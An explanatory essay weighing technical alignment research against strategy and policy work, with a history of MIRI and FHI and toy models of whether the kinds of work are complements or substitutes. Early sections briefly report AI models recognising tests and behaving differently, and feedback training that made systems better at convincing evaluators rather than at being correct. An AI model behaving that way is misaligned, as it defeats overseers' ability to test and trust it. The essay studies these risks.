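# Does AI alignment need dedicated technical researchers alongside strategy and policy work?

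## What are technical, strategic and policy work, and what exactly is in dispute?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) distinguishes four classes of existential catastrophe. In the first, humanity dies out. In the second, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them. A future in which everyone lives on under machines that nobody can correct could therefore qualify as an existential catastrophe.

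The worry about AI in particular starts with how it is made. Developers train a model on data and feedback instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully predict what it will do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin. In another experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and how to find out whether they do. Bengio and colleagues call it an open scientific problem.

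Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: the system must be able to undermine oversight, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed with the access and opportunity it needs. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because AI agents still failed at long tasks. But by July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, described capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Evidence for catastrophic scenarios remains thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found them only weakly plausible, and advised policymakers to treat this finding as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk. The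 dispute over dedicated technical researchers is mainly among people who already think the risk is worth working on but disagree about what the work should be.

### Three kinds of work on one problem

Some AI models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. When Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. People who want to reduce existential risk can respond to such a result in quite different ways.

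Technical alignment research, called Friendly AI research in older texts, develops methods for making AI systems pursue what their designers intend and for checking that they do. A technical researcher who reads the Apollo result asks how to build a test that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or how to find out a model's aims from its internal workings without relying on its behaviour. The product is a method and experiments that show where it works and where it fails, in enough detail for someone else to run it. Technical AI safety is a wider field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes in it filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. Control and alignment are different aims even where their tools overlap, because a misaligned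 system under good control might do little harm.

Strategy research is work on how AI is likely to develop and which interventions would help most. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, define strategy research in general as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". A strategy researcher might ask how far any plan for surviving advanced AI can rely on tests before release if those tests fail first on the most capable systems. The answer would rank goals by priority and explain the ranking, and it might recommend moving money from testing before release to monitoring after it. Much of the work is more routine. *A summary of current work in AI governance* gives surveys as an example of finished strategy work, since expert opinion on when AI will reach various stages informs many later decisions.

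Policy work is designing, advocating and carrying out laws, agreements and company rules on AI. The policy questions here are whether the law should require developers to let outsiders test a model before release, who those outsiders should be, and what should happen if the model plainly recognises the test. The work is finished when a rule is in force and an authority is able to enforce it. Drafting details matter a great deal, because a single loophole can make a statute useless.

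### Two ways of dividing the field

Rozendal and colleagues arrange research in levels. Values research is about what is worth wanting, strategy research is about how best to reach the resulting goal, and tactics research is about how to execute the resulting plan. For example, if the plan includes reducing competition around human-level AI, one tactical question is how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments over its development. Below tactics is implementation, which covers anything done to act on the plan. Two other kinds of research support every level. Informing research establishes what the world is like, and improvement research makes other research better.

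Technical alignment research has no level of its own in this scheme. Presumably most of it belongs with tactics and implementation, since it carries out a plan that involves aligned systems. Some of it is also informing research, because strategists need to know if, for example, a promising training method fails on more capable models. Rozendal and colleagues would put some resources into tactics, and even some into implementation, straight away, although it may seem natural to finish strategy first when technical work is placed at the lowest levels. They do warn that people who skip strategy act on implicit models, which are often wrong in a young field. But they argue that trials of tactics can clear up strategic uncertainties, and that a field with tactical capacity can respond faster to a strategic insight.

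People who work on AI safety also tend to sort themselves into four groups: strategy, governance, technical work and movement building. Each group approaches interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, differently. The technical group tries to improve it. The strategy group asks how much of the available money it should get. The governance group, which does policy work and the research behind it, asks what rule on interpretability would suit a particular setting. The movement builders ask what people in the field lack in order to do it well. Technical work gets its own category because this scheme divides people by occupation, whereas Rozendal and colleagues divide the work by question. Many people belong to more than one group, and a technical researcher may also advise a ministry.

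An older division of AI safety had only two parts, technical and strategic work. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses this division and counts research on international politics, efforts to discourage arms races and advice to governments as strategic. A complaint in an older text that "strategy" is short of people may therefore be partly about policy. Usage has never quite settled. Rozendal and colleagues suggest that "AI policy" may correspond to tactics research and "AI governance" to strategy and policy together, though they are uncertain.

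### Technical work in the service of policy

The line between technical work and policy is harder to draw than the others because much policy work needs engineers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can help governments identify where they need to intervene, choose between measures, or enforce them. It was lacking when policymakers in several countries took up watermarks, which are signals in AI-generated content that a detector can perceive but people cannot. It was still unclear whether existing methods would achieve what the policymakers wanted. Other open problems include how to verify the location of chips and how an auditor can test a model thoroughly using only its inputs and outputs. Laws that require outside tests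 will achieve little until the auditing problem is solved.

Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical governance research from alignment research by its purpose, since only alignment research tries to make AI systems safer directly. This distinction is hard to apply because the same engineering work can fall under either heading. Making a model resist malicious modification makes it safer and also gives regulators a new option, and Reuel and colleagues include such measures where they support governance. The Singapore document excludes policy research from its scope but lists hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments.

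"AI safety needs more technical people" is a different claim from "alignment needs more technical people". Someone who thinks policy must come first could still want many engineers, all working on audits and verification.

### Three claims

The proposition that AI alignment needs dedicated technical researchers, alongside strategy and policy work, runs together three claims.

1. The need claim: existential risk from AI cannot become low without technical alignment research.
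2. The dedication claim: this research requires dedicated researchers, that is, people whose main job is the technical alignment problem and who do not merely touch on it in the course of strategy, policy or product work.
3. The timing claim: the research should proceed now, in parallel with strategy and policy work, and not after them.

Someone who believes that nobody can learn to align very powerful systems at the present speed of development may still think that technical research is indispensable and will take people's full attention for whole careers. She may also argue that the first task is to secure a halt, since a solution that arrives after the systems do is useless. She then accepts the need and dedication claims but rejects the timing claim. An executive at an AI company might accept the need and timing claims but reject the dedication claim, reasoning that product teams will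 solve alignment as they go because customers will not pay for a system that ignores their requests. Someone who expects AI systems to take over the research before long may also doubt the dedication claim, or at least doubt that it will apply to humans for many more years.

The most obvious way to reject the need claim is to propose a permanent ban on building dangerous AI systems, since nobody would then have to align them. But such a ban might itself lead to an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, which includes a future where humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A ban on only some kinds of AI might not go that far, depending on how much of technological maturity is attainable without them, which nobody knows. Readers who would be content with a long, safe and technologically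 modest future have little reason to accept this part of the definition, and for them the need claim is much weaker.

Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. Proof that companies neglect unprofitable research would support the claim that technical alignment research needs dedicated researchers, but it would not show whether a treaty could make that research unnecessary.

### Whether the work must exist, and whether the next person should do it

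A hospital cannot operate without an anaesthetist. A hospital with forty anaesthetists and two surgeons should nevertheless hire a surgeon. People who argue about technical alignment research often slide from the first kind of statement to the second, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let V(T, S, P) stand for the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe when T people do technical alignment research, S do strategy research and P do policy work. The need claim says that V(0, S, P) stays too low however large S and P become. Advice to the next person depends on the marginal value of technical research, which is

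V(T + 1, S, P) − V(T, S, P),

and on whether it exceeds the gain from adding that person to S or to P instead. The need claim compares the world with one that has no technical researchers at all, while the marginal value starts from however many there already are. It also depends on S and P, and whether more policy work raises or lowers it (whether the two are complements or substitutes) is a separate matter.

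Rozendal and colleagues suppose that the cumulative value of each level of research follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, because the questions one level up are unsettled and the problems are vague and entangled. Value then climbs steeply as answers from the level above narrow the range of questions worth asking and each good result suggests several more. Eventually the big questions have either been answered or proved intractable, and further effort does more good one level down. If this is right, even indispensable work can be a poor choice for the next person when the curve is flat, whether at its start or its end.

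They concluded from this model that the next unit of effort in existential risk reduction should go to strategy research. But they added that the sooner one expects human-level AI, the stronger the case for acting on present best guesses instead of working out a strategy from the top down. They offered no data for the curves, and they wrote partly to explain the founding of Convergence, a strategy research organisation. A commenter on the article disagreed with the conclusion, arguing that this type of research had already found almost all the crucial considerations it reliably could.

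The effects of some kinds of work are also harder to measure than others. Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, built a mathematical model to compare what money achieves in strategy research and in technical research. According to the Future of Life Institute, technical projects fitted such models best because they have clearer feedback loops, while the effect of strategic work was hard to quantify. Such a comparison may favour technical research merely because its returns are easier to count.

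People are also not interchangeable, although the notation implies that they are. Rozendal and colleagues accept that people who have already specialised may do the most good where they are, even when a newcomer should go elsewhere. Their example is a moral philosopher who continues to do moral philosophy in a field that is short of strategists. The same reasoning could apply to a mathematician who has spent ten years on alignment theory, whatever the right advice is for a student who has not yet specialised.

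## How did existential-risk organisations come to divide the work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as they could, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up this assumption after looking into the alignment problem, and the institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shifted from hastening such AI to making it safe. MIRI (2024) dates the shift to about 2003, while Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date it to 2005.

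From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mostly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning generally. It trained people in rationality and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which introduced thousands of people to its ideas. Alignment research was a third activity and became its main one only later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had made a very large gift to the university. At first it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and AI was one interest among several. Its first major project, which the European Union funded, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Anders Sandberg, one of the early researchers, recalls that the staff delivered what the funder required while protecting some space for the questions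 they really cared about (Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). FHI had close ties to MIRI. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and LessWrong, the forum around which much of MIRI's community formed, grew out of a group blog that FHI started in 2006.

AI became a major focus at FHI when Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI kept expanding. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. In 2011 and 2012 FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. At the end of 2012, FHI and MIRI were both doing some strategy, some technical work and a lot of outreach.

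### MIRI chooses mathematics

By then MIRI had begun to give up some of its activities. Its rationality training became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and Singularity University acquired the Summit. In early 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and input from more than 20 outside advisors, the staff decided to do less outreach and to shift their research towards mathematics. When it explained the decision that April, MIRI (2013) sorted its past research into three kinds.

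Expository research writes up what a few experts already know but have only discussed in conversation or on mailing lists. MIRI calls strategy research "strategic research". Friendly AI research is about how to build an AI that can improve itself and still keep humane values. Some of its problems are philosophical, such as how to extrapolate human values, and nobody yet knows how to state them precisely. It also includes mathematical problems that people can state precisely but have not solved.

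One of the mathematical problems is the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI will replace itself with a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor will also act only on what it can prove. The AI then needs assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. So the AI has no straightforward way to approve a successor that reasons by the same rules as itself. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would eventually become mathematically precise like this one, as the notion of information had when Claude Shannon defined it in 1948.

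MIRI cut outreach because it doubted that more would add much value at the margin, and because FHI and CSER could do it with the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge behind them. It cut exposition because it doubted the value of producing more when a survey article and Bostrom's book were on the way. It also cut strategic research to a minority of its research budget, although it believed that more of this work would have high value if the quality was high.

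Few people could do good strategic research, and newcomers found it hard to catch up because most existing analysis had never been written up clearly. MIRI also thought its comparative advantage was in Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side. Finally, mathematics could win academic interest more easily, because a mathematician can enjoy a well-stated problem without thinking it matters to the world, while a strategy paper may depend on several assumptions that other researchers reject. MIRI gave the example of Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who commented on a draft result within hours of it appearing on MIRI's blog.

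These are good reasons for a small organisation to specialise, but they don't show that technical research reduces existential risk more than strategy does. MIRI was comparing what it could achieve with its own money and staff. Gowers's comment is evidence that the mathematics was interesting, but not that it would make AI safer. The criteria also favour the problems that are easiest to state. MIRI used two of them again, the difficulty of buying good work and the ease of attracting academics, to put the mathematical problems ahead of the philosophical ones, even though the philosophical ones included the question of human values.

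The decision also did not immediately create many full-time technical jobs. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky had spent most of the first quarter on it. MIRI relied on workshops for the mathematics, which cost only about $5,000 each. The first, held in November 2012 with four participants, had produced a new probabilistic logic that offered a way around Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI said it might hire mathematicians but first wanted to find out cheaply how to produce such results.

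MIRI's experience in 2013 reinforced its move away from strategy research but changed its view of exposition. In its review of the year, MIRI concluded that it should describe open strategic questions for others instead of running large strategy projects itself, because new evidence about the long-term future of AI took so much work to produce. It warned that a 2:1 update on one important variable, which requires evidence twice as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival, might take ten PhD theses' worth of work. Exposition, which MIRI had cut in April, now seemed to give more value for the effort than new strategy research, because MIRI and FHI had a large backlog of finished analysis that nobody had explained. An expert interview took a few hours of staff time, while an in-depth post took 10 to 60 hours.

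### Research for whom?

People at MIRI also disagreed about who would use the technical research. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or an organisation with the same function, building Friendly AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, was less confident that this would be best. When they revised the bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a mission statement that included research, raising awareness and advising others. The statement, which MIRI published that year, also allowed it "as necessary" to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

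Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build AI itself, and noted that few people expected a non-profit to build it first. The compromise let both men support the same research programme, but what else the programme needs depends on which of them was right. If MIRI builds the system, its researchers only have to convince one another. If a company or a government builds it, someone also has to persuade the builders to use the research, and MIRI had just decided to do less of the outreach that might help.

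MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was then at MIT, and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley. MIRI would finish a few strategy projects and leave most further strategy work to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers". That condition suggests how little capacity the arrangement had, since CSER and FLI might not yet have had anyone to do the work.

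MIRI thought the division was working. Outreach by the university institutes, and Russell's conversations at conferences, had led AI researchers to ask what technical problems they and their students could work on, and MIRI was writing an agenda that might answer them. But it had learned that newcomers struggled to contribute at workshops and needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. MIRI concluded that Friendly AI research was best done as a full-time career with few distractions, and that it was the only place offering such jobs. Since FHI had already hired Armstrong and Dewey, MIRI's claim to be the only employer holds only if Friendly AI research means something narrower than technical AI safety. Its conclusion about full-time work is an early version of the dedication claim, which it reached after a year of trying workshops.

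### What the money would pay for

FHI was not free to take on whatever MIRI gave up. In late 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh told prospective donors that about 80% of FHI's funds came from industry and academic grants. These paid for a lot of pure research on existential risk, but staff had to adapt some of their work to suit the funders. Public outreach, visitor programmes and further fundraising depended on donations, which made up the other 20% or so. So MIRI was leaving outreach to an institute whose main funders did not pay for it. Donations also funded one researcher who could work on whatever he or Bostrom considered most important.

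Sandberg's figures for 2005 to 2016 fit this account. The Oxford school that Martin had endowed provided 60% of FHI's funds, the reinsurance company Amlin 20%, and private donors 20%. Amlin funded a study of whether insurers were creating systemic risk by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models. FHI badly needed the project because one grant had ended and an application to replace it had failed. Sandberg did not think the topic was a natural fit. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw some benefit in it beyond the salaries, since good work on a mainstream risk would lend credibility to the more speculative research. He also preferred taking money from companies that might otherwise sponsor a rugby team, rather than drawing donors away from organisations with fewer sources of income.

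MIRI relied largely on donations and was not optimistic about finding corporate sponsors, because its work had little commercial relevance in the near term. Its fundraising was therefore precarious, but nobody required its research to resemble a normal academic project. FHI, by contrast, had to satisfy outside faculty members on its appointment panels, who wanted researchers whose output the academic community could understand.

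The donors had trouble choosing. Muehlhauser himself said it was hard to tell whether a donation did more good at MIRI, FHI, CFAR or the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which encourages people to choose careers and donations by how much good they do. One donor thought that a government or large corporation would probably build advanced AI, so making people there aware of safety was more useful than funding MIRI's research. Another replied that influence over governments was useless, and perhaps harmful, as long as nobody knew what to advise them. William MacAskill, a founder of CEA, argued that a dollar spent on recruiting more committed donors might bring MIRI or FHI more than a dollar. He also thought that spending about $70,000 on staff to write grant applications at CSER might bring in $1 million to $10 million. Each argument depended on a guess about who would build AI or what other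 donors would do, and the discussion ended without settling either question.

### The division breaks down

FHI's funding grew after *Superintelligence*. Its researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Unrestricted money let FHI expand in several directions at once, and it grew to around 40 staff. It had always done more than strategy and outreach. In 2015, Armstrong and three MIRI researchers wrote a paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. His colleagues studied how a system could learn safely with a human overseeing it. According to Sandberg, they published at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

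Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that some of these researchers were among the first to test alignment ideas in experiments. One of them, Jan Leike, helped after his time at FHI to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs and which every major language model now uses. He became head of alignment at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Companies had entered the field in part through the same small circle of people. Yudkowsky had introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor at the time, who became the company's first investor.

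Policy developed into a field of its own. MIRI's 2013 scheme had no separate place for it, although Bostrom and others at FHI were already advising governments. People at FHI came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because someone would still have to get it into use. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, which became FHI's largest team. Its researchers wrote about subjects including China's AI capabilities and how to share the profits of advanced AI. In 2021 the team left Oxford to escape the Philosophy Faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Governments also began to build their own capacity. Campos and Schiff cite the US AI Safety Institute, created within the standards agency NIST, as evidence that ideas from MIRI and FHI had reached policy.

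MIRI moved in the other direction, towards engineering, with a new set of alignment projects in 2017. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that this effort had largely failed. In 2014 MIRI had described itself as the only place offering jobs to technical researchers, but other places had since begun to hire them. MIRI had helped set up a shared workspace for groups including Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and often advised applicants who didn't fit its own unusual niches to try Redwood instead.

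The university connection that had made FHI look well suited to outreach in 2013 later hindered it. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it, and staff joked that the work of reading and writing that many emails was a unit called "the Oxford". From 2020 the Philosophy Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

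Former staff mostly blame the bureaucracy for FHI's closure, but Ough found that FHI also had a reputation for being difficult to deal with, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that being uncooperative had done it serious harm. A former assistant director said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The closure meant that strategy research lost the institute to which MIRI had left most of that work in 2014.

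### Who does what in 2026

MIRI made policy and communications its priority in 2023 and now works mainly on them. It kept a little alignment research and built a Technical Governance Team, which does "technical research in service of governance goals", according to MIRI's *Technical Governance Team*. On MIRI's blog, Joe Rogero has written about how states could verify an agreement to halt or limit AI development, which would require knowing where AI chips are and what people use them for. MIRI had chosen mathematics in 2013 partly because policy-relevant work attracted so little academic interest. Technical AI governance now has an academic venue at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the most influential in the field, which hosted its second workshop on the subject in Seoul in 2026.

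Not everyone agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who commented on the new strategy, thought research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more research to support regulation, for example through safety standards, and more effort to persuade government advisors and decision-makers at AI companies with technical evidence. The same argument from comparative advantage had led MIRI into Friendly AI mathematics in 2013, but she was using it to defend technical research that supports policy, which the old scheme had no category for.

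Donors now fund a much larger MIRI than in 2014, when it hoped to raise $1.7 million. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026. Its fundraiser missed its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave some $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI told donors that their money had led to alignment publications in the past and had more recently paid for its governance team and a book for the general public.

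Outside MIRI, the work is spread among many more employers than in 2014. Alignment researchers can work at AI companies or at non-profits such as Redwood. Sandberg describes AI governance as having grown by April 2024 from a small team based mainly at FHI into a worldwide network of think tanks and research institutes, with GovAI among the leaders. People also move between the two fields. Aaron Scher, who studies verification on MIRI's governance team, began with independent alignment research in 2023. He then managed four research teams working on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

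## Are technical and policy work complements or substitutes?

Technical and policy work are complements if adding people to policy work raises the value of one more technical researcher, and substitutes if it lowers that value. The recent growth of AI governance is therefore a reason to train more alignment researchers if the two are complements, and fewer if they are substitutes. Which they are depends largely on the policy, since a rule that makes every developer use a safety method affects the value of technical research differently from a treaty that stops anyone from building the systems.

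Nobody has measured V. The small models below use invented numbers and only illustrate which assumption leads to which conclusion.

### When success needs both

Let t be the chance that a workable alignment method exists in time, and g the chance that everyone who matters uses it. If success requires both, and neither chance affects the other, the chance of success is

t·g.

In this model, technical and policy work are complements. Raising t by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the chance of success when g is 0.5, but only 0.01 when g is 0.1. Likewise, better technical prospects make work on adoption more valuable. A law that requires developers to apply the best available alignment method achieves nothing until someone finds a method worth requiring, and even then the method may achieve little if half the industry ignores it.

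*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which workers can make mistakes in any of several tasks. It is named after the parts whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product needs ten tasks done correctly. If each worker has a 0.95 chance of getting their task right, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. If the chance is 0.99, they succeed about 90% of the time. Output therefore rises steeply with skill, and Kremer showed that workers who make few mistakes end up working with one another. The encyclopedia article *O-Ring Theory* adds the crucial assumption that a firm cannot replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones. If AI is similar, no number of policy advisers can make up for an alignment method that fails. The comparison is imperfect, because a firm that ruins its product loses customers to a better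 firm, while there may be no second attempt at aligning a very powerful system.

People with quite different views of the technical problem agree that solving it would not be enough. When Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, was asked which parts of reducing existential risk were most neglected, he named policy work and international coordination, even though MIRI was then concentrating on mathematics. He said that working out how to build an aligned AI was only part of the problem, because someone also has to ensure that an aligned AI is what gets built, and an international arms race would make that much harder.

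Krueger (2023) argued in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, that things could go badly even if every system were aligned. He asked his audience to imagine that everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. Many people would probably start to exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. Roughly the same thing could happen if AI systems faithfully served their users. If they served their developers instead, a few people would hold extreme power. He allowed that norms might adapt if the change were smooth enough.

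We can include this worry by letting w be the chance that people can govern a world full of aligned systems. The chance of success is then t·g·w. If w is 0.5, the chance of failure is still 0.5 even when t and g are both 1. When g is 0.5, the gain from raising t by 0.1 falls by half, to 0.025. Krueger's argument therefore makes policy more important, but it doesn't make technical work a substitute for it.

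### A halt as a second route

A lasting halt to advanced AI changes the picture because it would succeed without any alignment method. If h is the chance that such a halt holds, the chance of success is

h + (1 − h)·t·g.

Technical work now matters only if the halt fails. With g at 0.5, raising t by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the chance of success when h is 0, 0.025 when h is 0.5, and 0.005 when h is 0.9. The cross-derivative of success with respect to t and h is −g, which is negative, so technical work and work on a lasting halt are substitutes. The cross-derivative with respect to t and g is 1 − h, which is positive unless the halt is certain, so technical work and policy on adoption remain complements. Using the single letter P for both kinds of policy obscured this difference. The two policies are also substitutes for each other, because whether developers would adopt a method matters less when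 a halt is more likely.

The formula also makes the need claim more precise. If t is zero, the chance of success is h, so the claim means that either nobody can make h high or a lasting halt would not count as success, as it might not on Bostrom's definition. Suppose a lasting halt is worth a fraction v of full success. The formula becomes h·v + (1 − h)·t·g. Its cross-derivative in h and t is still −g, so the two remain substitutes whatever the value of v. But the value of making a halt more likely is now v − t·g, which is −0.12 if v is 0.6, t is 0.9 and g is 0.8. Someone with those estimates should oppose a lasting halt, but should strongly favour one if they put t at 0.1 instead.

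The chance of failure in the original halt model is (1 − h)(1 − t·g), because failure requires both routes to fail. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) analyses extinction risks in the same form, using three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that a threat gets past each layer, given that it has passed the ones before.

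If each of the three layers fails half the time, the chance of extinction is 0.125. Lowering one layer's chance of failure by 0.1 then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.025. If the other two layers each fail only one time in ten, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.001. So a layer is worth more when the others are weak, whereas technical work is worth more when adoption is likely in the product t·g, because that model multiplies chances of success rather than chances of failure.

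Cotton-Barratt and colleagues nevertheless recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers, because returns diminish. Once people have made the cheapest improvements to one layer, the next dollar does more elsewhere, though a small budget may run out before that happens. Two kinds of work can therefore be substitutes and both deserve money. They also advise comparing how many times one can halve each layer's chance of failure, because halving any of them halves the total risk. A layer that is nearly certain to fail may be a poor investment if it is very hard to improve. For example, people might be able to do little to stop a large asteroid strike from becoming a global catastrophe, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. People reason the same way about AI when they neglect a lasting halt because they think it is politically hopeless, or when they give up on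 alignment and work only for a halt.

They did not model interactions between layers, although they note that traffic restrictions in a pandemic could slow research on a treatment. For AI, such interactions could be large. A promising alignment method might make governments less willing to stop development, so that raising t would lower h. The paper also classes a hostile AI as an agent that could anticipate people's plans for survival. Layers that fail independently against an asteroid may all fail together against such an AI.

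### Policy that buys time

A pause of a few years does not remove the need for an alignment method, but it gives researchers longer to find one. Suppose each researcher has the same small chance of finding it in any given year, whatever has happened before. With R researchers and T years, the chance that someone finds it is

t = 1 − exp(−λRT),

where λ is a measure of how tractable the problem is. Let λ be 0.001, which gives one researcher a chance of about one in a thousand per year. If a policy extends the available time from 5 years to 10, t does not change at all when there are no researchers. It rises by 0.086 with 20 researchers, by 0.148 with 40, and by 0.117 with 400.

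The gain falls at the end because an extra researcher makes an extra year more productive, but also makes it more likely that the field has found a method before that year begins, in which case the year adds nothing. The cross-derivative with respect to R and T is λ(1 − λRT)·exp(−λRT), which is positive while λRT is below 1 and negative above it. The sign changes when the chance of success is about 63%. The gain from extending 5 years to 10 is greatest, at 0.25, with about 139 researchers. If the problem were ten times harder, the peak would come at about 1,390 researchers.

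People who think alignment is hard therefore have more reason to see a pause and technical research as complements. Someone who expects the field to succeed in the time available has less need for more of either. The model treats all years alike, but the extra years would be worth less if a pause also kept researchers from training the AI models they need to study. If λ halves during the second five years, the extension adds 0.044 for 20 researchers instead of 0.086.

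A much more detailed model shows the same pattern. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A month of delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the existing systems for another month. If safety research produces no knowledge, delay makes matters worse because it only adds exposure.

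Gan also varied how much knowledge each month of safety research produces. The table compares the chance of catastrophe at full speed with the chance after a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. The last column is the difference.

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Risk at full speed | Risk with a pause | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
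| 0.75 | 85.7% | 60.0% | 25.7 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0 |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 25.1% | 37.9 |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 15.3% | 35.8 |
| 2 | 31.6% | 5.8% | 25.8 |

Better safety research at first makes the pause more valuable, because each month of it removes more danger. As the research improves further, less danger is left to remove, and the pause becomes less valuable. The evidence for where the peak falls is weak, because Gan fitted the model to the 75% and 40% in the baseline row, which came from judgements in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates. The simpler formula treats the discovery of an alignment method as a single event, but the rise and fall does not depend on that assumption.

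### What multiplication leaves open

People who say the field needs both kinds of work often rely on the product t·g without stating it. If there is no halt, the product does show that success requires both t and g to be above zero. It doesn't show where the next person should work, which depends on how much they would change each factor. Suppose t is 0.5 and g is 0.1, and that a year of someone's work might raise t by 0.05 if it were technical or g by 0.02 if it were policy. The policy work would be twice as valuable, adding 0.01 to the chance of success rather than 0.005, because it raises g by 20% while the technical work raises t by 10%. If the starting values were reversed, the technical work would be much more valuable. The product also doesn't support the dedication claim, since product teams or AI systems could raise t.

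The two chances are also unlikely to be independent. If alignment is easy, researchers will probably find a method, and it will probably be cheap enough for everyone to use. If alignment is hard, both are doubtful. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with t and g both 0.9, or hard, with both 0.1. Each then averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of success. The actual chance is 41%, because t and g are either both high or both low.

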